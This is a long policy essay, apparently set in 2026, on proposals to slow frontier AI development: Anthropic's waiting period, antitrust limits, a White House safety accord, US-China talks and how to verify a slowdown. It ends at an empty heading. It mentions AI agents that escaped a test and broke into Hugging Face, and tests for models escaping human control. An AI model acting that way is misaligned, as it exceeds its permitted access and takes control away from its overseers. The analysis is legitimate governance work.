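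An individual researcher's choice differs from the company's. If Anthropic shut down, the race would lose a competitor, but if one researcher leaves, Anthropic can hire another, perhaps a less cautious one. This is a reason to stay, at least for people who work on safety. It is a weaker excuse for people who make models more capable, because a good replacement would speed up development just as much, and a slow search for one would delay the company.

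Resigning can also have effects beyond the vacancy. Amodei published his call for a slowdown four days after Coxon resigned, though nothing shows that the resignation prompted it. The July letter carried weight because its signatories still worked at the companies. Resigning and staying may work best together, since a threat to leave means little if nobody ever does, and employees couldn't write such a letter if everyone who worried had already left.

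## A common pace for American companies

The employees' July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The first signatories, on July 28, came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller labs such as Thinking Machines (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). Amodei signed it, and according to Willison (2026), so did Pachocki of OpenAI and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence.

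A government can't slow several companies at short notice if nobody has decided what to measure or who will check. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that this groundwork has to come first, or coordination will either fail or rely on much cruder methods. OpenAI's statement supporting the letter described the need as more distant, saying that at some point "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement". Altman sounded more concerned after the Hugging Face attack, saying on a podcast quoted by Axios that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to adapt.

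Companies that say they want to slow down also want a law to make them do it, and Anthropic's conduct shows why. Amodei wants a legal wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, but acting alone, Anthropic will wait only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to competition and pressure from investors.

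In Constantin (2026), *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Amodei calls even a six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that is three months ahead loses half its lead if it alone stops for six weeks. If every company stops, it still loses some revenue but keeps its lead.

Asking for a law also requires little of a company, which can keep racing until the law passes. Anthropic's 14 days and its delayed training run are some evidence that it is sincere, but they are much smaller steps than those it asks everyone to take together.

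### Amodei's plan and his rivals' answers

Amodei's September essay set out three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic took the first step alone, and Amodei calls it the key to verifying any later promise to slow down.

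Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all backed the essay. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, adds Satya Nadella of Microsoft to the list and notes that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to all of them, disagreed. Agreeing committed the others to little, since the second step contained no number or date. Google DeepMind has not obviously changed course. On November 29, according to Constantin, it credited self-improvement for the latest Gemini model's leap in ability.

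Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that on the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Amodei would mostly limit how fast models improve or require safeguards to keep up, whereas Altman and Brockman would limit how capable models may be at a given time. The two approaches might have much the same effect if the capability limit rose steadily. But if it stayed fixed, companies would reach it and have to stop, which Amodei opposes.

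### Why the companies can't simply agree

The leading companies could agree on a slower pace among themselves without waiting for legislation, but that might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to produce less is one of the clearest examples. Companies that agreed to improve their models more slowly would give customers worse products than they would have gotten under competition. Customers who sued and won could collect three times their losses.

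A good motive does not excuse an agreement to limit competition. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that it banned competitive bidding because low bids led to unsafe structures. The Court replied that Congress had already chosen competition, so anyone who thought competition was dangerous should ask Congress for an exemption.

An earlier case is even closer to AI because it concerned an alleged agreement among rivals about how fast to develop a technology. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled by accepting a ban on such agreements. The carmakers had allegedly delayed something that would have protected the public, though, whereas AI companies would be delaying something that might harm it.

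Some kinds of cooperation are legally riskier than others. Courts often accept common safety standards, so a shared test for dangerous hacking skills would probably hold up in court, while an agreed cap on research compute would be much easier to challenge. Even publicly offering to slow down if rivals do the same carries some risk for a chief executive, because regulators have treated similar offers about prices as invitations to collude. Amodei says only that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

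That support could take several forms:

- **A law that sets the pace.** Each company would then be obeying the government and not making a deal with its rivals. Companies may lobby for such a law together, even if it would reduce competition, so the July letter and the executives' appeals are on safe ground.
- **A letter from the Justice Department.** Companies can describe a plan and ask whether the department intends to challenge it. A favourable answer helps, but it doesn't stop customers or state governments from suing.
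- **The Defense Production Act.** The president can sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and companies that carry them out have a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power during the Covid-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. It would need a president who regarded slowing AI as a matter of defence.

Informal encouragement from officials does not exempt companies from antitrust law. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies could not excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that federal officials knew about it and approved.

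### What the companies signed at the White House

On September 29 the companies did sign a joint document, with the president. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that six firms signed it. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were among them, and Huang of Nvidia attended the meeting. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists four layers of protection for frontier models:

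1. controls on the AI systems;
2. monitoring inside the company;
3. independent audits;
4. oversight by the company's board.

The auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The companies also promised to work to keep their AI from hacking or otherwise entering systems "in unintended ways", as OpenAI's agents did in July.

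The accord is voluntary, or "morally binding", though it leaves room for legislation later. Trump likened it to a constitution. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord does not limit how fast companies may improve their models, and it cannot give the government power to block a model. In Gan's model, the companies keep racing under an accord of this kind.

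Antitrust law may be part of the reason, since promising audits is legally much safer for rivals than promising a slower pace. But the simpler explanation is that Trump did not want a slower pace. At the same meeting he repeated his support for building data centres quickly.

The accord still has some value. Amodei notes that it calls for industry-wide steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed. A company that has publicly accepted independent audits will also find it harder to argue later that a law requiring them is unworkable.

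### Five principles for a law

Amodei's November essay outlines legislation for the second step of his plan. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

1. **Risk assessments.** A company would have to assess a new frontier model each time it started training it or using it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would have to test frontier models. The government could block releases, and also training and internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
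3. **Embedded evaluators.** All frontier companies would have to admit them, as Anthropic and OpenAI now do by choice.
4. **A speed limit.** A much more capable model could not help to improve future models until a waiting period had passed.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** The government would either cap the compute that companies use for AI research, or block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

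The rules for internal use go further than checks before release, which would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack.

On the fifth principle, CyberScoop reports that Amodei is open to both versions but more "enthusiastic" about blocking unsafe models, because it gives companies a reason to build safer ones. He suggests that a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could decide when a company must stop. Lifland prefers a compute cap, though he also supports giving the government power to block models. He thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature for decisions about blocking to avoid disputed judgements. Amodei hopes a well-defined process will keep those judgements from being arbitrary or secret.

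Lifland has the better argument for now. A regulator can count chips and check how they are used, but nobody can yet reliably tell whether a very capable model is safe. Anthropic's head of alignment science says there is no plan for aligning superintelligence, so it is hard to see what evidence a company could give the regulator that such a system is safe. Amodei is right, though, that a cap slows careful and careless companies equally and does not reward either for becoming safer.

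### How the waiting period would work

Suppose a company finishes a new model on January 1 and the law requires a 60-day wait. Until March 2, its researchers must keep using the previous model for any work meant to make future models more capable.

How much the wait delays research depends on how much better the new model is. Say the old model makes research three times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it four times as fast. During a 60-day wait, researchers using the old model do 180 days' worth of unaided work instead of 240. With the new model, they can make up the missing 60 days' worth in 15 days, so the wait delays them by 15 days. If the new model made research nine times as fast, the delay would be 40 days. The delay is therefore short while models improve in small steps and longer when a model is much better than the last. *A 60-day waiting period would delay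 ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) is consistent with this, and quotes Amodei's comparison of the wait to "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop".

The wait also limits how many times a year the loop can run. If each model must wait 60 days before it can help build its successor, a chain of models that each help build the next can grow by at most about six models a year, however capable they become. With a 90-day wait, the limit is about four. The wait does not limit how much better each model can be than the one before.

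During the wait, the company could still use its older models for research, buy more chips and train larger models. Under Anthropic's 14-day version, as Parekh describes it, researchers can use the new model for safety and security work straight away, which gives that work a small head start. The wait itself would not stop the company from selling the new model, but if it were sold before the wait ended, a Chinese developer might be able to use it for research that American companies could not yet do with it.

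Amodei would apply the wait only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might release many slightly better models and claim that none of them qualified. Regulators would also have to separate capabilities research from safety research, though a tool that finds flaws in a model's reasoning could serve both. Because this research happens inside the company, only someone with access to its internal records could tell whether it was complying.

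Two groups have estimated the effect, but both used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The superintelligence figures below are from Gould and Bostock, and the rest are from Lifland.

| Delay to | 14-day wait | 60- to 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI that fully automates AI research | about 2 weeks | about 2 months |
| AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months |
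| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The delays are short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Lifland's figures for the longer wait also assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which he calls generous. Even so, a waiting period does more than the delay Anthropic announced for its next training run. Because most research continues during those six weeks, he estimates that they delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he suspects the true figure is slightly higher.

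### The draft bill that leaked

Anthropic was already circulating a bill in Congress when Amodei published these principles. Politico published the confidential draft on October 16. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The November essay goes further than the draft on three points.

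| | Draft bill | November essay |
|---|---|---|
| Who may test models | Evaluators need no licence | Government agencies, or outsiders they license |
| When the government may block a model | If it shows a court that there is an imminent risk of catastrophe | If the risk to the public is unacceptable, after an administrative process |
| State laws | Overrides some of them | States may go further in most areas |

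The second difference is probably the most important. A regulator could rarely prove that a catastrophe was imminent, especially for a model still in training, so it might never have used its power under the draft.

Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws because it was "not precise enough". By the end of November, Amodei was arguing, in a passage Mowshowitz quoted, that a federal bill should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling". He also wanted AI companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they obey the new rules.

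The backlash may have changed Anthropic's position, or the company may have drafted only what it thought Congress would pass. Being strict is also easier in an essay than in a bill, because nobody can enforce an essay. Anthropic's next draft will be better evidence of what it wants.

### Whose interests would the rules serve?

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. The leaked draft supports the charge better than the essay does, because overriding state laws and making it hard for the government to block a model would both have suited a large AI company.

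Audits and evaluators cost roughly as much for a small company as for a large one, so rules like these can protect big companies from newcomers. Amodei's rules would apply only near the frontier, so they would spare most start-ups but could still burden one that was about to catch up. Safety thresholds could also work against the leading company, which would reach each one first and might have to stop while others caught up.

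Karpf objects that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. An equal waiting period would tend to keep the companies in their current order, which suits the leader. That would give the companies behind a reason to object, yet Altman and Musk agreed. They may fear the danger too, or they may like a rule that makes competition less expensive for all of them, which antitrust law is meant to prevent. Even if they have both motives, a rule written by Congress is safer than a private agreement, because other people can change its terms and companies outside the leading group can argue against it.

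The rules can be good even if Anthropic would gain from them, just as seat belt laws can be good even though seat belt makers profit from them. But Anthropic's interest is a good reason for someone else to decide how long the wait lasts and who enforces it.

### Too slow for China, too fast for safety

Treasury Secretary Bessent and House Speaker Mike Johnson fear that slowing American companies would let China take the lead. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei also asks Congress to pass three bills, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, to strengthen US control over chips.

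The waiting period would probably be shorter than the American lead, but it would use up much of it. If the lead is six to nine months and the wait delays AI that can do most white-collar work by three and a half to five months, one to five and a half months of the lead would remain. The United States might keep slightly more because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to copy, but each month of lead would also matter more by then.

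Other critics think the proposals are too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the September essay, Häggström thought that Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h and that the only safe option was to stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, Häggström revised the 50 to 85. If there were six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and the point Häggström fears, waiting 14 days for each would add up to 84 days.

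Gould and Bostock compare the effect of a 60-day wait with the extra year or two that Amodei himself hoped for in September. The wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. Their two results suggest that each extra day of waiting adds roughly two days of delay, and slightly less as the wait gets longer. If that trend continued, a year's delay would require a wait of at least six months, though this is only a rough estimate.

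Amodei can reply that his plan would let an agency lengthen the wait substantially, and that the fifth principle could slow companies further. Lifland also sees some value in the 14 days, because companies and evaluators would learn to run a waiting period before a longer one became necessary. But a starting length tends to become the normal one, and the agency would have to lengthen it just as the companies' new models were becoming most valuable.

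The plan isn't necessarily about right just because one side finds it too strict and the other too lenient. Four months may be too short to make superintelligence safe and still be most of the American lead, in which case Bessent's and Häggström's concerns are both justified.

### The prospects in Congress

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception of Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic as "chilly". But Democrats will take control of the House and Senate in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*), and their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, has promised to make AI regulation a priority. Voters seem open to regulation. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, 55% said it would be good to slow AI development, and 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

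Trump could still veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. He is more likely to accept audits and incident reports, which resemble the accord he has already signed, than a waiting period or a cap on research compute. If Congress passed only the parts he would accept, the government would learn much more about the race, but each company would have nearly as much reason to hurry as before.

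## What Washington and Beijing say about a joint slowdown

Slowing both Chinese and American companies would take an agreement between Washington and Beijing, and by early December 2026 neither government had publicly proposed one. The two governments had agreed that people should stay in charge of certain military decisions and that their talks about AI should continue.

### The diplomatic record

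In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." It was their first substantive joint statement on the security risks of AI. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, recalls in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that it took more than a year to negotiate. He explains that Beijing tends to distrust American proposals for reducing risk. Russia had also opposed similar wording in international bodies, so agreeing would put China visibly at odds with Russia. Earlier in 2024, diplomats and experts from both countries had met in Geneva for their first talks on AI risk. They identified areas that needed more work but achieved little else.

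Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, first in Beijing in May. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the Beijing meeting with making the two countries' discussion of AI more pragmatic.

The second was in Washington in late September, less than two weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown. Trump had already responded in Ireland the day after Amodei's essay, saying he wanted to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins". *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) reports that he accepted the need for some regulation but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". Officials preparing for the summit were more cooperative. They met in New York and discussed sharing information about AI risks and warning each other early of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree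 to open AI incident reporting channel*.

At the White House on September 24, Xi said AI must always stay "under human control". Trump wrote on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) interpreted this to mean that he still opposed guardrails.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the governments used the summit to set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". It was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use it, or what each government would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.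 Analysts saw no major breakthrough, but they valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

The two governments described the deal differently. The White House called its subject "super intelligence", Trump's new name for AI, and said both sides had agreed to use the term. But the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) uses "AI" throughout, and China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects" the American change. Though trivial, the difference is a reason to be careful with either government's account of what the other has accepted.

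Trump played down the announcement within a day. According to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), he said that he and Xi hadn't spent much time on AI, that he "would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot", and that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". On October 2, three days after the companies signed their voluntary accord, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he was still refusing to work with China on AI safety.

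Trump sounded slightly more open on November 19, when he met Xi in Shenzhen during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation while Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate on safety. But Trump also told reporters that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Bessent was more specific in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), saying both leaders accepted that no major military operation should begin without a human involved.

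This understanding would be much broader than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is less firmly established, because the 2024 wording was a joint text and this is one American official's description of a conversation. Thorbecke notes that China's official account of the AI talks was a single line about coordination, security risks and human control, with no mention of armed forces. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. The understanding also wouldn't have applied to the Hugging Face attack, since those agents belonged to a company, not an army.

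Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

Washington and Beijing have partly swapped positions since 2024. Back then, Washington spent a year persuading Beijing to sign one sentence. Now Xi asks for coordination while Trump holds back. Beijing may have become more worried about AI. But a country also risks little by asking for something the other side has refused, and the country that is behind usually has more to gain from working together.

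### What Chinese officials and state media object to

Xi doesn't ask anyone to slow down in any of his statements. When reporters asked about Amodei's proposal on September 14, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that AI should develop openly and for everyone's benefit, and that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would get in the way of governing it. So Beijing officially supports human control of AI and coordination between countries, but it doesn't officially hold that development is too fast.

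The state-run Global Times has been blunter. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who think that Amodei and the officials who rejected his plan both want to contain China. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua says that when it gets harder to stay ahead, "you want everyone else to slow down". Li Yong, who studies trade, calls the slowdown a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments haven't given them an overwhelming lead.

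Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026) gives the evidence for this view. Amodei's essay appeared the day after news of Anthropic's plans to sell shares. Anthropic had recently agreed to buy computing power worth $35 billion from one supplier, $45 billion from another and more than $100 billion from Amazon over ten years. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, says the leading companies want to turn a short-term advantage into a permanent barrier, "completing the shift from racers to rule-setters".

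The best evidence for the charge is Amodei's own essay, in which he openly writes that the United States must stay ahead and that Washington should tighten its chip controls. The computing contracts are weaker evidence, because under his plan companies would keep selling AI and would still need chips to do so. Ma also predicted that "no company will actually slow down". Since then OpenAI has cancelled a release and Anthropic has delayed a training run, though only by weeks. If the only aim were to hold China back, slowing American companies would be an odd way to do it, because that alone would shrink their lead. The plan favours the United States only if the chip controls work or China slows down too.

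### Warnings from Chinese scholars and scientists

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing objects to the idea of an AI race. Xiao argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that one country's gain is not simply another's loss, because supply chains, researchers and open-source software cross borders. Xiao adds that calling AI development a race rewards speed over safety and makes it politically awkward to share information about risks. It also increases mistrust, because each government starts to see the other's precautions as hostile moves.

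Xiao thinks this mistrust is especially dangerous because an AI accident can look like an attack. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face in July, Beijing would have had to decide within hours whether the United States was behind it.

But Xiao does not propose a joint slowdown and considers sweeping agreements unrealistic while trust is so low. He recommends small steps, such as exchanges between safety testers, exercises that simulate an AI failure, shared definitions of terms, and a way to communicate about incidents. The September summit produced an agreement on incident communication.

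Some Chinese scientists have worried about AI for years. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* looks at three of the most outspoken, so their views may not be typical.

- **Huang Tiejun**, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, co-wrote a 2021 paper on the risks of AGI and signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. He has since said that it is better to build stronger shields than to blunt the spear, meaning that defences should speed up while AI keeps advancing. He expects AGI in about 2045.
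- **Zhou Bowen**, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that safety and capability should improve at the same rate. His laboratory does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities.
- **Zhang Bo** of Tsinghua, one of the founders of the field in China, said in 2022 that "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security, so he has a commercial reason to stress the danger.

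Taken literally, Zhou's rule would require a developer to hold back its models if its safety research was lagging, which is close to what Amodei proposes. Huang's later position is closer to that of Americans who want faster defences and no slowdown.

It is hard to know how much such statements matter. Chinese experts rarely contradict the Communist Party in public, and some may talk about safety mainly to look far-sighted. Huang's academy, for example, has produced little safety research. But Logogram doubts that the warnings are propaganda for foreigners, because the scientists gave most of them in Chinese to Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them abroad.

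Chinese companies and officials have recently begun to act on some of these worries. One analysis cited by Thorbecke found that developers had published a safety report for only 3.6% of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026. This autumn the internet company Tencent published an 81-page report on its newest model that included tests by outsiders, and DeepSeek paid a third party to assess whether one of its models could escape human control. A government framework released in September lists loss of control as a risk, and officials have announced plans for a law covering AI from development to use.

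These steps weaken the claim that China doesn't care about safety. But publishing a safety report doesn't slow a company down much, in China or in the United States, so they are little help in judging whether Beijing would accept a limit on how fast it develops AI.

### Is China racing for the same goal?

Some Chinese companies appear to want AGI, as American companies do. Their leaders talk about it, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, recently said that making recursive self-improvement safe would take international cooperation. He would have little reason to say so if he thought recursive self-improvement was a fantasy or somebody else's problem. DeepSeek's test for escape from human control suggests that it also takes the prospect of very capable systems seriously. Chinese models are close enough to the best American ones to make the ambition believable. Qi cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index,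 which puts the overall performance gap at 2.7%.

The government's priorities look different. Its plans emphasise using AI in industry, and it has not pooled the country's chips for a single big attempt at AGI. The investment bank JPMorgan, also quoted by Qi, describes China as competing hard on "cost, openness and distribution". In spring 2026, Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, more than the American share. Giving models away helps them spread around the world, but it fits poorly with a race for a decisive secret advantage.

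China's limited purchases of Nvidia chips also suggest that Beijing expects a long contest. Bessent said in November that Chinese orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip China may import, had been scarce because China was trying to build its own chip industry. Yet the Council on Foreign Relations calculated that large imports would give China more computing power than it can yet make itself. If Beijing believed that whoever reached superintelligence in the next two or three years would dominate the world, it ought to take every chip it could get. Accepting less computing power now in return for independence later makes more sense if Beijing expects the contest to last for decades.

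This evidence is only suggestive, because Bessent has an interest in playing down the sales, Beijing may fear that Washington would cut off the supply, and Chinese companies can rent chips abroad. Priorities can also change quickly, especially if officials come to share the timelines common in San Francisco. If they share Huang's estimate of 2045, they will see little reason to race or to slow down.

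Most likely, several Chinese companies are trying to reach AGI while their government is mainly trying to build a strong economy, a capable army and an independent chip industry. That should make it easier for Beijing to accept a limit on only the most advanced research, because it could keep spreading today's AI through its factories. But a government that doesn't expect superintelligence soon also has less reason to give up anything to prevent it.

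Beijing can reasonably ask the same question about the United States, where the answer is clearer. The American president says in public that there is a race and that he intends to win it. Even if the situation is a stag hunt, those statements give Xi little reason to hold back.

### One proposal, two readings

Suppose that American models are eight months ahead, companies in both countries now move equally fast, and neither copies the other. The table shows what the gap would be after a year under four possible rules, measured in months of progress at today's speed.

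| Rule | Gap after a year | Who is likely to object |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries stop training better models | 8 months | Beijing |
| Both halve their speed | 8 months | Beijing |
| Nobody may go beyond today's best model | None | Washington |
| Only American companies halve their speed | 2 months | Washington |

People call all four a slowdown, and the first and third could both be called a pause. But in the first, each country stops where it is, so China stays second for as long as the rule lasts. In the third, American companies wait at the limit and Chinese companies reach it eight months later. If both countries halved their speed, China would need 16 months instead of eight to get to where American companies are today, even though the rule looks fair.

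A limit on chips raises the same problem. If both countries halved their research compute, the United States would keep its roughly seven-to-one advantage. If both accepted the same number of research chips, the advantage in research would disappear. An American negotiator would naturally call the first rule equal treatment, and a Chinese negotiator would naturally call the second rule equal treatment.

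The current gap of six to nine months makes both fears reasonable, because a freeze would preserve a meaningful American lead, yet China could erase that lead within a year. If the United States were five years ahead, China could not catch up during a one-year agreement, and Washington could accept a common ceiling without much worry. If the two were level, a freeze would not put either at a disadvantage.

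Export controls make a joint slowdown harder. Amodei would keep them in place during one, and Beijing would see that as slowing down while its rival keeps trying to hold it back. Dropping the controls would answer that complaint, but China would then be buying the chips to overtake American companies while they slowed down.

Each side might lose less than it fears. Under a common ceiling, the United States would give up its lead in models, but it would still have far more chips than China and could run many more copies of its models. Under a freeze, China would stay behind at the frontier, but it could keep spreading AI through its economy, and its chipmakers would have time to improve. A government has the most reason to care whose best model ranks higher if it expects the next few models to decide everything. But that government should also worry most about losing control of those models,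 since it expects them to be so powerful.

### Win first, talk while competing, or cooperate

The Trump administration holds that the United States should win first. Trump has suggested that winning would itself help with the risks, and Bessent says that an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are already using. This position assumes that China would exploit any American restraint and that the winner could control what it built. The first assumption may be right, but the second looks weaker after the summer of 2026, when agents from one of the leading American companies escaped from a test. An American lead also does not stop hackers from downloading a Chinese model, although better American models can help defenders find and fix weaknesses.

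The administration does not follow this position strictly. Although it says it must beat China, it has set up a dialogue and an incident channel with China and licenses the sale of H200 chips there.

In office, Sullivan worked to preserve the American lead, and he still wants to, but he thinks that the fiercer the competition gets, the more the two governments need to discuss its dangers. He assumes that Chinese leaders distrust the United States but will accept narrow agreements that serve their own interests. His evidence is the 2024 statement, which also shows how slow this method is, because a single sentence took a year of talks. If the length of the tasks AI can do doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year.

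He also explains why arms control is an imperfect guide. Algorithms are harder to count than missiles, and the same model can advance medicine and help build a weapon. The threats come from terrorists and AI itself as well as other states. Experts also disagree about how far and how fast AI will advance, whereas nuclear negotiators knew roughly what a bomb could do. Most important for a slowdown, competing private companies develop AI in the United States. An American president could not promise China a slower pace without the power to impose it at home, and the September accord does not give the government that power.

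Others want the two countries to treat safety as a shared priority. Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, calls the claim that America must race China "a self-serving con". Hyams, who used to run the job site Indeed, sits on the board of a political group that campaigns for AI guardrails. Hyams argues, "If we slow down, they are likely to slow down," because Chinese companies own only about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity and advance largely by distilling American models. Hyams also says that Beijing has its own reasons for caution. China already regulates AI more tightly than most countries, and in September the head of its Ministry of State Security argued that AI threatens party rule.

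That last point is stronger than an appeal to goodwill, because the Communist Party would also lose control of a system that escaped its developers. But a party that fears losing power may respond by controlling what chatbots say and who may use them, without slowing research. China's existing rules on deepfakes and child protection do little to limit how capable models become.

The claim about distillation is easier to test, but an American slowdown would take about eight months to affect Chinese companies that copy American models. If American companies halved their speed and Hyams was wrong, they would have lost half of an eight-month lead by the time anyone could tell.

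## Checking that a rival has slowed, and what happens if it has not

When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States might pause AI if the risks became intolerable, he said he didn't know and gave China as the reason: "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, which quotes him, argues that an agreement can work only if each country can confirm that the other is keeping to it.

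*Verification* means confirming, without relying on trust, that a rival has slowed. It has to catch a serious breach early enough for the other side to respond before the cheat gains a decisive advantage, but it doesn't have to catch every breach. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites a 1989 American assessment of how to verify START, then a planned treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. The assessment separated collecting information, judging whether any cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time. A country that can only collect information can see its rival overtaking it but can't respond in time.

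### Months to notice and months to gain

Suppose American models are eight months ahead, both countries agree to stop, and China secretly carries on. The United States takes six months to notice, and its companies need another month to restart. At today's speed, the secret project makes seven months of progress in that time and is still a month behind. If AI makes research twice as fast, the project makes 14 months of progress and ends up six months ahead.

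| Speed of the secret research | Progress in seven months | Position when American companies restart | Time the United States has to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's speed | 7 months | 1 month behind | Under 7 months |
| Twice as fast | 14 months | 6 months ahead | Under 3 months |
| Four times as fast | 28 months | 20 months ahead | Under 1 month |

A secret project would probably be slower than an open one, because it could use only uncounted chips. Under the square-root rule, a project with a sixteenth of the compute works at a quarter of the speed. Even if AI made research four times as fast, such a project would advance only at today's pace, and the United States would again have almost seven months to notice. An agreement can therefore work even if some chips stay hidden, as long as the hidden projects stay small.

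### What an agreement could limit

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that many proposals focus on compute because frontier AI needs enormous amounts of it and because large data centres are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. But an agreement could limit compute at several points, or limit something else.

| Limit on | How outsiders could check | How a cheat could get round it |
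|---|---|---|
| Data-centre power | Satellite images, heat and electricity use | Install better chips, or move existing ones from customers to research |
| Number of AI chips | Manufacturers' records and inspections | Smuggle chips or hide some of those it makes |
| Size of training runs | Records and checks inside data centres | Split a run across many sites, or use a better algorithm |
| Compute used for research | Inspectors and logs inside the company | Disguise research as work for customers |
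| Release of models | Public information | Use the model in secret |

The limits that outsiders can check most easily are often the least useful. Anyone can see whether a company has released a model, but a ban on releases would not restrict internal tests like OpenAI's in July. A cap on research compute would slow the dangerous work, but satellite images can't show whether a chip is training a model or answering a customer's question.

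### A cap on gigawatts

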